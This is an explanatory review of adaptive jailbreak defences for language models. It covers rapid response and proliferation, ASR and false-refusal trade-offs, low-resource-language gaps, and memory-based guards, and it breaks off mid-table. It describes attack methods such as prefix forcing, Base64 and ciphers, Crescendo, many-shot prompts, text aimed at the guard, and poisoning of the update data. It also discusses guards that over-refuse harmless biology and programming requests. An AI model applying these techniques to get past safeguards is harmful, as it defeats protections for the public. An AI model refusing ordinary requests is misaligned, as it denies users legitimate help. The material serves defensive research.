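# Why jailbreak defences built from observed attacks miss rare attacks and low-resource languages

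## How jailbreak defences learn from observed attacks

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model produce content that its safety training or filters should prevent. It disguises or reframes a request that the model is trained to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime, so that the model answers it. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines an attack as taking a prompt P that the model would refuse and submitting a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. The attack strategy is the method of turning P into P′, and the same strategy may work for many harmful topics. A jailbreak that works across a wide range of topics is called a universal jailbreak.

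Safety training does not stop every jailbreak, so developers add guards, or safety classifiers, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe and can block it. An input guard reads the prompt before the model does. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) builds its defences around input guards because they add little delay and let the model stream its answer to the user. However, an input guard has to judge how the model will respond from the prompt alone. An output guard reads the response itself, where any harmful content is visible unless the attacker has asked the model to encode it.

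A guard can also read the whole exchange, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, trained small classifiers to label responses and tried adding extra information, such as the text's emotion and sentiment. Only adding the user's original query improved the results significantly with all three text encoders they tried. Companies may use several guards at once. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which sets out the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, describes guards that read inputs and outputs in real time.

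### The update cycle

Some guards stay as they were on the day of release. An adaptive defence changes after deployment, in response to attacks that its developer has observed. (The similar term "adaptive attacker" refers to the other side: someone who changes the attack in response to the defence.) The update cycle of an adaptive defence has four steps:

1. An attack succeeds against the deployed system.
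2. The developer recognises that it succeeded.
3. The developer draws a general pattern from the attack.
4. The developer deploys an update that blocks inputs fitting the pattern.

Jailbreaks are usually recognised only after the user has the harmful answer. Peng and colleagues likewise assume that the checks that would reveal a jailbreak, including human review, may be too slow or too expensive to run while the model is responding. In their experiments, a large language model acts as the reviewer, and they treat its verdicts as correct. The experiments therefore measure how well a defence learns from attacks that someone has noticed, but not how many go unnoticed.

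Developers look for successful attacks in several places. Anthropic, for example, runs offline monitors, which can be more accurate than its real-time guards because they have more time and computing power. It also pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and it works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation. It then ranks what it finds by severity.

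Drawing out the pattern is hard because the developer may have only a single prompt about a single topic, and blocking that exact text would achieve very little. Peng and colleagues use a method they call jailbreak proliferation. A language model summarises the strategy of the observed attack, then writes many similar attacks aimed at other harmful topics. The developer trains the guard on these variants together with harmless requests. Other defences use filtering rules or a store of past attacks for the guard to consult. Anthropic also uses proliferation, and aims to reinforce its classifiers within "days to weeks" of a discovery, depending on how serious the threat is.

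Anthropic's response to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shows how a defence is built from an observed attack. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and later that month the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier also flags harmless programming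 requests more often. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a different one.

An attack has to succeed before the defence can learn from it. How much this matters depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid updates alone may be inadequate where a single output could do substantial damage. The approach suits cases in which an attacker needs a long series of answers. Anthropic's advisers on biological and similar weapons told the company that most of the risk from AI assistance lies in long processes with repeated interactions. If they are right, the developer has some time to notice the attacker and fix the weakness.

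### Attack success and false refusals

Researchers usually describe a defence with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Suppose a tester sends a system 1,000 jailbreak attempts and 10,000 harmless requests, with the following (invented) results:

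| System | Successful attacks | ASR | Harmless requests refused | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a guard | 400 | 40% | 100 | 1% |
| Model with a lenient guard | 20 | 2% | 150 | 1.5% |
| Model with a strict guard | 5 | 0.5% | 1,200 | 12% |
| System that refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 10,000 | 100% |

ASR and FRR need to be read together, because a system that refuses everything has the best ASR and a model with no guard has the best FRR. The lenient and the strict guard could be the same classifier with different thresholds, since most classifiers produce a score and the developer decides how high it must be before the system blocks a request. Lowering the threshold reduces the ASR and raises the FRR, even though the classifier has learned nothing new.

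Careful studies therefore hold either the detection rate or the refusal rate steady while they measure the other. When Peng and colleagues retrained a guard, they set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that catches 95% of jailbreaks when it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary prompts. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a measure of robustness alone could have been misleading, because an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but also refused a great many harmless requests. A later version was about as robust on synthetic tests, with only a 0.38% increase in refusals.

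The two layers of a guarded system combine by multiplication. Zhang and colleagues calculate the chance that an attack both works on the model and escapes the detector as

eASR = ASR × (1 − TPR),

where eASR stands for evasion attack success rate and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. In the example above, a model that gives in to 40% of attacks, behind a guard that catches 95% of them, leaves 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%. The formula assumes that the guard catches the attacks that would have worked as often as it catches the rest. An attacker who designs prompts to beat both layers together will do better than the product suggests.

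Both rates also depend on which prompts the tester chooses. A guard may rarely refuse ordinary chat but still refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for. An ASR is an average over the attacks the tester chose, so a low figure may mean only that the test contained attacks the guard was already built to block.

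### Why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes for why jailbreaks work, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these objectives can conflict. An attack that exploits competing objectives uses a prompt that the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction or writing an implausible continuation. In one family of these attacks, the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, after which a refusal would read oddly. On a set of 32 harmful requests, this worked on GPT-4 in 22% of cases. When the researchers replaced the agreeable phrase with a neutral greeting, the figure fell to 6%, which suggests that the phrase itself caused much of the effect.

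Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training does not cover abilities that a model gained in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from a huge and varied body of text. Safety training is much narrower, so when a request arrives in a form that the model can interpret but that safety training did not include, the model may answer it. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The strongest version of the attack succeeded on GPT-4 in 34% of cases. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo it succeeded in 3%, and in 91% the outcome was unclear, mostly because the model could not interpret the input, so it was safer here only because it was less able. These models are from 2023 and the rates are out of date, but the argument about ability and safety training does not depend on those particular models.

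Low-resource languages fall under mismatched generalisation, and Wei and colleagues list translation among the ways to exploit it. A model can learn a language from its pretraining text, but *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025), which introduces a multilingual guard, points out that safety work has concentrated on English and a few other widely studied languages. The exposed languages should therefore be those in which a model can give a useful answer but has been trained on few examples of refusal. A language the model can barely process is of little use to an attacker, for the same reason that Base64 was of little use against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

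Wei and colleagues call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This also applies to guards. A guard that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it, and a small guard that is weak in Telugu has much the same problem when the model it protects handles Telugu well.

Wei and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is indirect because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers do not sufficiently understand why safeguards fail. Researchers continue to use the distinction to classify attacks, though. Zhang and colleagues use it to compare 19 earlier detectors, and judge that 18 can handle attacks based on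 competing objectives but only 10 can handle those based on mismatched generalisation.

### What can be new to a guard

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike a classifier's training data. The term covers at least three situations, which differ a good deal in difficulty.

The attack may be a new variant of a strategy in the guard's training data. Peng and colleagues use OOD in this sense. In one of their tests, they train the guard on harmful requests in two simple codes and then test it on requests in Morse code. The whole strategy may also be new, as when a guard trained only on coded requests faces an attacker who leads the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns. Or the language may be new, and the request itself may be ordinary. Bansal and Mishra use the closely related term "out-of-domain" for languages missing from their training data.

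A defence that stops new variants of a known strategy may still fail against a new strategy. Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, is an early example. Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4. But an attacker who could choose among all 28 methods they counted would have succeeded on all 32 requests. The model also refused a harmless request framed as role play, so it had apparently learned to recognise the frame more than the harm. This is a risk whenever a defence learns from examples of one strategy.

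The three are not always easy to tell apart. One of the "variants" in Peng and colleagues' tests adds an encoding to a multi-turn attack, which could also count as a combination of two strategies. Another translates some of the words. A claim that a guard copes with OOD attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows what was new in the test.

### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and labelled data, however many people speak it. Researchers have no agreed threshold. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) analysed 150 papers on such languages and found that definitions drew on four aspects: social and political conditions, human and digital resources, the available data and tools, and how much say speakers have in what technology gets built. Among the languages studied most often, a lack of labelled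 data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how well-resourced it is. Quechua has millions of speakers but still counts as low-resource. Kalaallisut, an official language of Greenland with about 50,000 speakers, ranks lower for digital support than Cherokee, which has around 2,000.

The amount of ordinary text in a language affects how well a model understands it, while the amount of labelled safety data (examples marked as safe or unsafe) affects how well a guard can learn to judge requests in it. Mismatched generalisation should be worst in languages that have a fair supply of text but almost no safety data.

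Studies of guards differ on which languages they count as low-resource. Atil and colleagues include Swahili, along with Bengali and Telugu. Bansal and Mishra put Thai, Icelandic and Slovenian in their low-resource test group, but count Swahili and Filipino among the 13 "high-resource" languages they train on, although their Swahili safety data was machine-translated from an English dataset. Two papers can therefore both report results for low-resource languages without covering any of the same languages, so the names of the languages are more informative than the label.

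## Blocking an attack strategy after seeing a few examples

Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response in November 2024 as an alternative to building a defence that no attack can beat. They had little hope of building such a defence, because a decade of research on image classifiers, with thousands of papers, had made limited progress towards one, and attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences for language models within hours of release. How well rapid response works depends on how much a defence can learn from a handful of examples, so they built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench to measure that.

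### RapidResponseBench

The benchmark covers six attack strategies, each in an ordinary and a changed version. The changed version represents an attacker who alters an attack to get round an updated defence.

| Strategy | Ordinary version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request until the target answers | Also translates, misspells or breaks up some words |
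| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program that the model has to complete | Hides it in a paragraph that the model has to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads the conversation towards the topic over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
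| Cipher | Puts the request into a simple code | Uses Morse code |

The researchers first update the defence using a few successful attacks in the ordinary version (one, five or 25 per strategy, for example). They then test it on new attacks in the ordinary version, which they call in-distribution, and on attacks in the changed version, which they call out-of-distribution. Each of the three sets of attacks uses 100 random requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. No request appears in more than one set, so a defence that had only memorised the topics of its training examples would do badly.

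The researchers protected OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models with public weights, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama-Guard-2, a guard model from Meta, checked the prompts. To measure false refusals, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT queries filtered to remove inappropriate content.

Llama-Guard-2 blocked the plain version of many-shot jailbreaking every time, so the researchers added text addressed to the guard in order to include the attack in the benchmark. This worked because the guard is also a language model and tends to follow instructions. The modified attack still never succeeded on GPT-4o, and the researchers left it out of the tests on that model.

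### From one jailbreak to a thousand

All five defences that Peng and colleagues compared depend on jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model applies the strategy of an observed attack to other harmful topics. The model made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over the topics, and imitated one jailbreak at a time. Peng and colleagues assumed that a real developer could not tell which observed attacks used the same strategy, so their method doesn't require sorting them. Proliferation resembles automated red-teaming, in which a language model searches for new attacks, but in proliferation the model has to stay close to the observed attack.

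A model with safety training may refuse to write jailbreaks, even for a defender. Peng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and wrote the start of its replies so that it would comply. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Rapid Poison* when they rebuilt the method with newer models. GPT and Claude refused the task, so the researchers used Google's Gemini, whose safety filters customers can adjust.

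The variants sometimes fail to reproduce the original attack. Peng and colleagues report many such failures and show two. For a Cipher attack, the model produced text that decodes to a muddled question about a device for getting into a network. For Skeleton Key, it kept the framing but ended with a harmless request for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. A guard trained on such a prompt may learn to flag the framing alone, which could make it refuse harmless requests. The successful copies they show come from PAIR, Crescendo and ReNeLLM, which disguise requests in ordinary prose or code. Enciphered attacks may be harder to copy because the model has to encode the text correctly as well as imitate the strategy, but two failures are too few to rank the strategies.

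Even so, the variants made a large difference. With one observed jailbreak per strategy and no proliferation, the best defence let through 12% of attacks, averaged over the ordinary and changed versions. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, the figure fell to about 1.3%. In the run without proliferation, the researchers repeated the single observed jailbreak until the data set was as large as in the other runs, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples.

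The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. For the best defence, the strongest model gave an ASR about 40% lower than the weakest, though the improvement was not steady across models. The other four defences gained very little from a stronger model.

### Five ways to update the defence

Two of the five methods change Llama-Guard-2 or its input. Guard fine-tuning trains the guard further on the observed jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless queries. With six strategies, there are roughly 6,000 attacks in the training data. The few-shot guard uses examples instead of further training. For each incoming prompt, the system finds the five most similar attacks in its collection and adds them to the guard's input.

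Two other methods put a simpler filter in front of the model. The first uses regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of characters, such as a given phrase followed by any number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to write one for every observed jailbreak and every variant. The system tested each pattern, and Claude revised those that missed the attack or matched a harmless query, with up to five attempts per pattern. The filter blocks a prompt if any pattern matches. The second method, an embedding classifier, uses a small model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts receive similar numbers. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) then learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless queries.

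The last method, the defence prompt, adds text to a suspicious prompt instead of filtering it. For each known attack, Claude writes a short reminder of the model's principles, which should make the model refuse the attack but still answer a similar harmless request. When a new prompt resembles a known attack, the system appends the matching reminder before passing the prompt on. Without proliferation, the defence prompt beat both guard fine-tuning and regular expressions. But it barely improved as the number of variants grew, and the other two overtook it.

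### Results after one example

Guard fine-tuning did best. After a single example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the ordinary versions and by 93.6% on the changed ones. The changed attacks therefore kept 6.4% of their original success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% that the ordinary ones kept.

With 100 requests per strategy and three target models, the test of ordinary attacks contains about 1,700 attempts, so an ASR of 0.2% would mean only three or four successes. One more success would change the rate noticeably, so the reported fall in ASR by a factor of more than 240 suggests more precision than the test can give. It is safer to conclude that the ordinary attacks had almost stopped working.

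An average over six strategies can also hide the defence's failure against one of them. If the six changed versions had been equally successful at the start, the same 93.6% reduction could mean that five no longer worked and the sixth was still 38% as successful as before. An attacker who can choose among strategies would use the sixth.

Regular expressions also did well on the ordinary versions, cutting the ASR more than fifteenfold after one example. On the changed versions, the performance of regular expressions and the embedding classifier dropped much more than that of guard fine-tuning. For regular expressions, the reason is fairly clear. A pattern that recognises an instruction to complete a table will not match an instruction to complete a paragraph, and a pattern that looks for the correct spelling of a word will not match a misspelt or encoded version. Several of the changed versions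 alter the text in these ways.

The embedding classifier doesn't need an exact match, but it can use only what its small model captures about a text. A person would see Morse code and a substitution cipher as two forms of the same trick, but their embeddings may have little in common, and logistic regression can only draw a flat boundary through the examples it has. The few-shot guard's results support this explanation. The guard uses the same embedding model to find similar attacks, yet its performance fell less on the changed versions, probably because a language model makes the final judgement and can recognise similarities that the embeddings miss.

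All five methods led to more refusals on WildChat, by a margin that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. Guard fine-tuning added the fewest, which may be partly because it trained the guard on harmless WildChat queries. Llama-Guard-2 had probably never been trained on WildChat, so these queries made it better at judging that kind of conversation in general. If a developer's guard has already been trained on its users' normal traffic, fine-tuning might add more refusals for the same protection.

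All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. Huang and colleagues have since used the method with Llama Guard 4, a newer and larger guard, training it until it correctly classified at least 90% of held-out examples for each of three strategies (PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo). However, they started from 300 observed jailbreaks per strategy, so their results provide little evidence about learning from a single one.

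### What the changed versions test

The 93.6% figure applies to new variants of strategies that the guard has already seen. Peng and colleagues never withheld a whole strategy, so they did not measure, for example, how well a guard that had seen only the other five strategies would block Crescendo.

Some of the variants were not entirely new, because the researchers trained the guard on all six strategies together and the strategies share techniques. The changed version of PAIR translates words, misspells them and inserts random characters, but ordinary ReNeLLM attacks do all of these things too. The changed version of Crescendo encodes the user's messages. The training data already included ordinary Crescendo attacks, and the Cipher examples contained encoded requests, though with different codes and in a different setting.

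The changed version of many-shot jailbreaking may have looked almost the same as the original to Llama-Guard-2, which can process only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The researchers cut the middle out of any longer prompt, so if both versions exceeded the limit, the guard received texts of similar length, however many examples the attacker had added.

This test is useful because real attackers do recombine known parts. But the researchers chose a fixed set of variants themselves, and nobody studied the updated guard to find out what it still missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it, and leave that question to further research.

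Anthropic is more hopeful about blocking new strategies. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites the company's earlier experiments with Constitutional Classifiers as evidence that training against one category of jailbreak can protect against entirely different ones. That would make each update more valuable than RapidResponseBench can show, but the benchmark provides no evidence of this wider protection.

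### Conditions for success

Peng and colleagues recognise that, besides a good update method, the developer has to find new jailbreaks and respond to them quickly, and that each individual failure has to do little harm.

Developers can find new attacks most easily if most of the people who discover weaknesses mean well and use much the same strategies as those who don't. A developer can then learn about a dangerous attack from a well-meaning person who also found it. For this reason, Anthropic has paid outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimates that a skilled tester who spent 50 hours on a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour.

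Reports may also come in faster than a developer can handle them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls for better channels through which outside researchers can report jailbreaks. One of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Fixing them one at a time would be slow, but proliferation works best on jailbreaks made from the same few parts, so a single update might stop many of them.

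To respond quickly, an organisation needs clear procedures and an efficient way to develop, test and release a new guard. Peng and colleagues also warn that future attacks may be harder to block than the six they tried.

The harm from a single failure depends on what attackers want and how they work. Peng and colleagues ask whether people who find a jailbreak tend to try it on something minor first, such as getting the model to swear. If so, the developer may see the jailbreak before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Anthropic estimates that an amateur weapon-builder would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, people who had got the model to answer seven still needed at least three hours of active effort to get the eighth answer, so a working jailbreak did not give quick access to everything.

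Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate could be wrong. Someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out over months without asking anything further, in which case an update a week later would not help. Anthropic considers this less likely than a long exchange and left it out of its main analysis, though it believes its safeguards reduce this risk too.

### How developers use rapid response

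When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its safety policy required it to show that it could fix jailbreaks promptly. Anthropic described the research on proliferation as an important part of its reason for believing that it could, but noted that the technique works less well on out-of-distribution attacks.

Anthropic has two tiers of response to jailbreaks. It can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, without major changes to the rest of the system. An attack that exposes a more fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. The choice depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how many questions it works on, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what the fix would cost, and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

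The company tested proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier version of its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained on variants of the earlier half and tested on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, about a twentyfold reduction. Testing on later prompts is more realistic than testing on invented variants, because the later prompts are what the attackers did next. The reduction is much closer to the fifteenfold one that Peng and colleagues found for changed attacks than to the 240-fold one for unchanged attacks. The attackers may have varied their methods over time, which would explain this, although the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

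The test still does not show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar strategy. All the prompts came from one exercise, and many of the later ones may have continued the attackers' work from the earlier half. Anthropic does not say how many of the later prompts used a strategy absent from the training data.

Producing a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deployment could add days. Training is therefore a small part of the one to ten days that Anthropic allows for a response.

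The update also raised the classifier's false-positive rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. WildChat would probably not have revealed this, because ordinary users ask too few such questions to change the average much. Anthropic thinks the classifier had begun to block biology more generally, and that more harmless examples from advanced biology could correct this. In 2026, the new classifier for Claude Fable 5 had a similar side effect on programming requests, which suggests that false refusals are likely to rise in the harmless subjects closest to the attack.

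Anthropic expects some future attacks to get past these measures entirely. It predicted that a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. Limits on how long Anthropic may keep users' data also restrict its monitoring, because it can't search conversations it has deleted. In the April 2026 revision notes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported completing an internal study of how changes to its data retention rules could improve its safeguards.

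Huang and colleagues write that OpenAI has proposed similar methods that use AI agents. Their own experiments test a weakness in the update process, which learns from text that attackers have written. They found that an attacker who corrupted 1% of the training data through this text could make the guard refuse up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of the attacker's later jailbreaks. A developer who uses proliferation therefore needs to check both the original jailbreaks and their variants before training on the variants.

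## Guards that store lessons from past attacks

Some adaptive defences store what they learn in an external memory and leave the guard's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to every prompt, unchanged. The system searches this memory whenever a new prompt arrives, so a new entry can take effect on the next prompt. Retraining, which changes the weights, is slower even when it is largely automated. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated system at the security company Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours to adapt a guard to a new threat. People can also read a memory entry and delete it if it is wrong. Because the method works through prompts, a developer can use it to protect a model whose weights another company keeps private.

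An early example, *RePD* (2024), keeps a database of known jailbreak templates. It finds the template most like the incoming prompt and shows the model an example of how to separate the real request from the template around it. Attackers who adapt to this defence can still often get past it. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) examines how many examples such a database needs before it can stop a new attack, and whether a search can find the right examples among many other kinds.

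Ming and colleagues object that a system can't store an attack until it has encountered it, and that stored attacks protect only weakly against variants. The first objection applies to every defence that learns from observed attacks. To deal with variants, several systems from 2026 store a description of the attack's method instead of the attack itself.

### Rules written after a failure

Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, start with an empty memory and add rules when attacks succeed. Their system handles each prompt in six steps:

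1. A language model labels the attack method. It picks a label already in the memory, "other" if none fits, or "benign" if it sees no attack.
2. The system retrieves at most two rules. It looks first for rules with the same label, then for rules about similar methods, and finally for rules that share keywords with the prompt.
3. A language model decides whether to refuse outright, refuse more gently or answer normally. If the system has found no rule, it answers normally.
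4. The protected model answers under that policy.
5. A language model acts as judge and scores the answer for harmfulness from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more means that the attack succeeded.
6. After a success, a language model writes a rule that describes the method and tells the system to refuse it.

The rules leave out the harmful topic. In one example, an attacker hides a request for help attacking software inside several layers of fiction, in which characters invent other characters. The model answers, and the system writes a rule against nested role play. That rule later stops a request about firearms in the same disguise. The memory keeps at most four rules for each label and discards duplicates.

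The system never writes a rule for a prompt that it labelled benign in the first step. If the labelling model mislabels a disguised attack as benign, the system adds nothing about the attack to its memory, even when the judge correctly classifies the answer as harmful, so the same disguise could keep working.

Hu and Hooi tested four families of attack, using harmful requests from AdvBench. They started each family with an empty memory (a "cold start"), so the test prompts could not leak into it beforehand, and sent the prompts in a fixed order. The system could use only rules from earlier failures in the same stream, and those failures counted towards the final attack success rate. For the published results, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead of the model whose judgements the system learned from.

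One of the families, CodeChameleon, encrypts a request and wraps it in a programming task. It succeeded in 57.0% of attempts on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests made no difference. AutoDefense, which has several models check the user's intent and the response, reduced the success rate to 18.3%, and Hu and Hooi's system reduced it to 1.4%. If the stream contained all 520 AdvBench requests, 1.4% is about seven successes. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a newer model from Google, the same attack succeeded 5.1% of the time without a defence and 0.8% with the rules.

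When the attacks on Gemini came in batches of 20, the system cut the attack success rate to nearly zero after the first batch for all four attack families. But each stream contained only one family, so the system received the same kind of attack in every batch, starting with the first.

It is less clear how much of the protection requires a memory. AegisLLM, another defence that uses several language models, stores nothing between requests. In Hu and Hooi's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it let through between 1% and 4% of attacks, depending on the family. On DeepInception, the family that uses nested fiction, it let through 1%, compared with 3.5% for the rule memory. The rules clearly matter within Hu and Hooi's own system, since the attack success rate rose substantially when they stopped the system from writing new ones. But a developer who can run several model calls per prompt may get similar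 results on these attacks without storing anything.

The rules also led to more false refusals. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The system refused 3.6% of them with an empty memory and 9.6% with rules for all four families. Hu and Hooi blame the labelling model, which wrongly labels some of these prompts as attacks, and not the growth of the memory. But a wrong label can lead to a refusal only when the memory contains rules for the system to apply.

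### Recording what to permit

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that memories cause false refusals when they record only what to block. Membrane stores its lessons in entries called cells. Each cell lists an attack strategy, the kind of help requested and the intended harm, along with conditions for blocking a request and for permitting a harmless one that looks similar.

In one case, the guard let through a request for places to sell ivory undetected, which the attacker presented as research into wildlife trafficking. Its harmless counterpart was a question about where in South Africa people can legally watch elephants. The system used this pair to write a cell about persuasion that includes legal wildlife watching among the things to permit. Cells are filed by strategy, using a list of eight that includes persuasion, role play and encoding, with an "other" category for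 anything else. The ivory cell can therefore also help the guard judge a persuasive request on an unrelated topic.

When a prompt arrives, Membrane searches the memory in two stages. It first uses embeddings to find up to 15 cells whose text resembles the prompt. This search is deliberately broad, since the guard cannot use a cell that the search misses. A language model called the Retrieval Critic then discards the cells that clearly do not apply, because irrelevant cells make the guard less accurate. The guard reads the remaining cells and decides whether to block the prompt.

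Membrane learns from pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It checks whether the guard let the harmful prompt through or refused the harmless one. One language model then chooses whether to create, revise or delete a memory cell, or change nothing, and another writes the cell's text. Ordinary code rejects duplicate or badly formed cells. The memory can hold 200 cells.

Choi and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time to see what each contributed. They took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and used a language model to write a harmless counterpart to each. The figures are averages over undisguised requests and six kinds of jailbreak. An attack counts as successful if the guard lets it through, even if the model behind the guard would have refused.

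| What the guard can use | ASR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Past prompts and the guard's verdicts on them | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Cells with conditions for blocking only | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Cells with conditions for blocking and permitting | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| The same cells, written from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| The same cells, with the Retrieval Critic | 11.2% | 3.9% |

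Most of the fall in attack success rate (ASR) came from describing attacks by method instead of storing them as they were. This change also more than tripled the false refusal rate (FRR) compared with no memory, but adding a harmless example to pair with each attack removed the increase. Giving each memory cell a place for permitted cases achieved little without these examples, because the system had little to put there.

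Membrane also reduced false refusals on XSTest, from 16.0% without the memory to 9.1% with it. A growing memory raised the rate on the same test in Hu and Hooi's system. The two systems use different models, so the percentages are hard to compare, but the opposite changes in the rate support the case for recording what to permit.

Retrieval-Augmented Defense (RAD), which Guangyu Yang and colleagues presented in 2026, looks up known attacks that resemble the new prompt. In HarmBench tests by Choi and colleagues, RAD missed 11.3% of ReNeLLM attacks and Membrane missed 0.3%. Both did worse against AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that searches for jailbreaks and stores the strategies that work. RAD missed 60.6% of its attacks and Membrane missed 20.5%. AutoDAN-Turbo mixes many techniques, so its next attack is less likely to resemble an example the defence has stored.

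RAD did not refuse too much, however. Its FRR was between 2.8% and 4.4%, depending on the attack, and Membrane's was between 2.9% and 6.1%. On this test, then, the problem with storing only attacks was missed variants, as Ming and colleagues would predict. RAD was also faster, taking 6.3 seconds per prompt compared with 12.9 for Membrane, although it called a language model 11 times and Membrane only twice. Without the Retrieval Critic, Membrane took 2.3 seconds and was slightly less accurate.

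Stored lessons help only if the guard's model can apply them. Choi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in most of their experiments. When they repeated the AutoDAN-Turbo test with other sizes of the model, 85.0% of attacks got through with the 4-billion-parameter version and 8.8% with the 32-billion-parameter version. A developer who chooses a small model to save money may therefore gain little from good lessons.

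### An unfamiliar attack in live traffic

Choi and colleagues also tested the guard on attacks missing from its memory. They left out one of the six jailbreaks, built a small memory from the other five, and sent the missing attack as live traffic, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. The guard had to decide on each prompt before the system could learn from it, and no request appeared twice. A separate model reviewed the decisions without seeing the correct labels. The researchers repeated this for each of the six attacks on both HarmBench and AgentHarm, a set of tasks for agents (models that use tools), which made 12 streams of traffic.

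They summarised the results with a score called F1, which here combines the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless requests allowed:

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)].

A system must do well on both to score high, and one that refuses everything scores zero. F1 improved on 11 of the 12 streams by more than sampling error could explain. Four of the streams show the range. The first figure in each cell is for a memory frozen before the stream began, and the second is for the last part of the stream, when the system had learned from most of it.

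| Benchmark and missing attack | ASR | FRR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, PAIR | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% | 88.5 → 88.9 |
| HarmBench, FlipAttack | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% | 89.7 → 97.2 |
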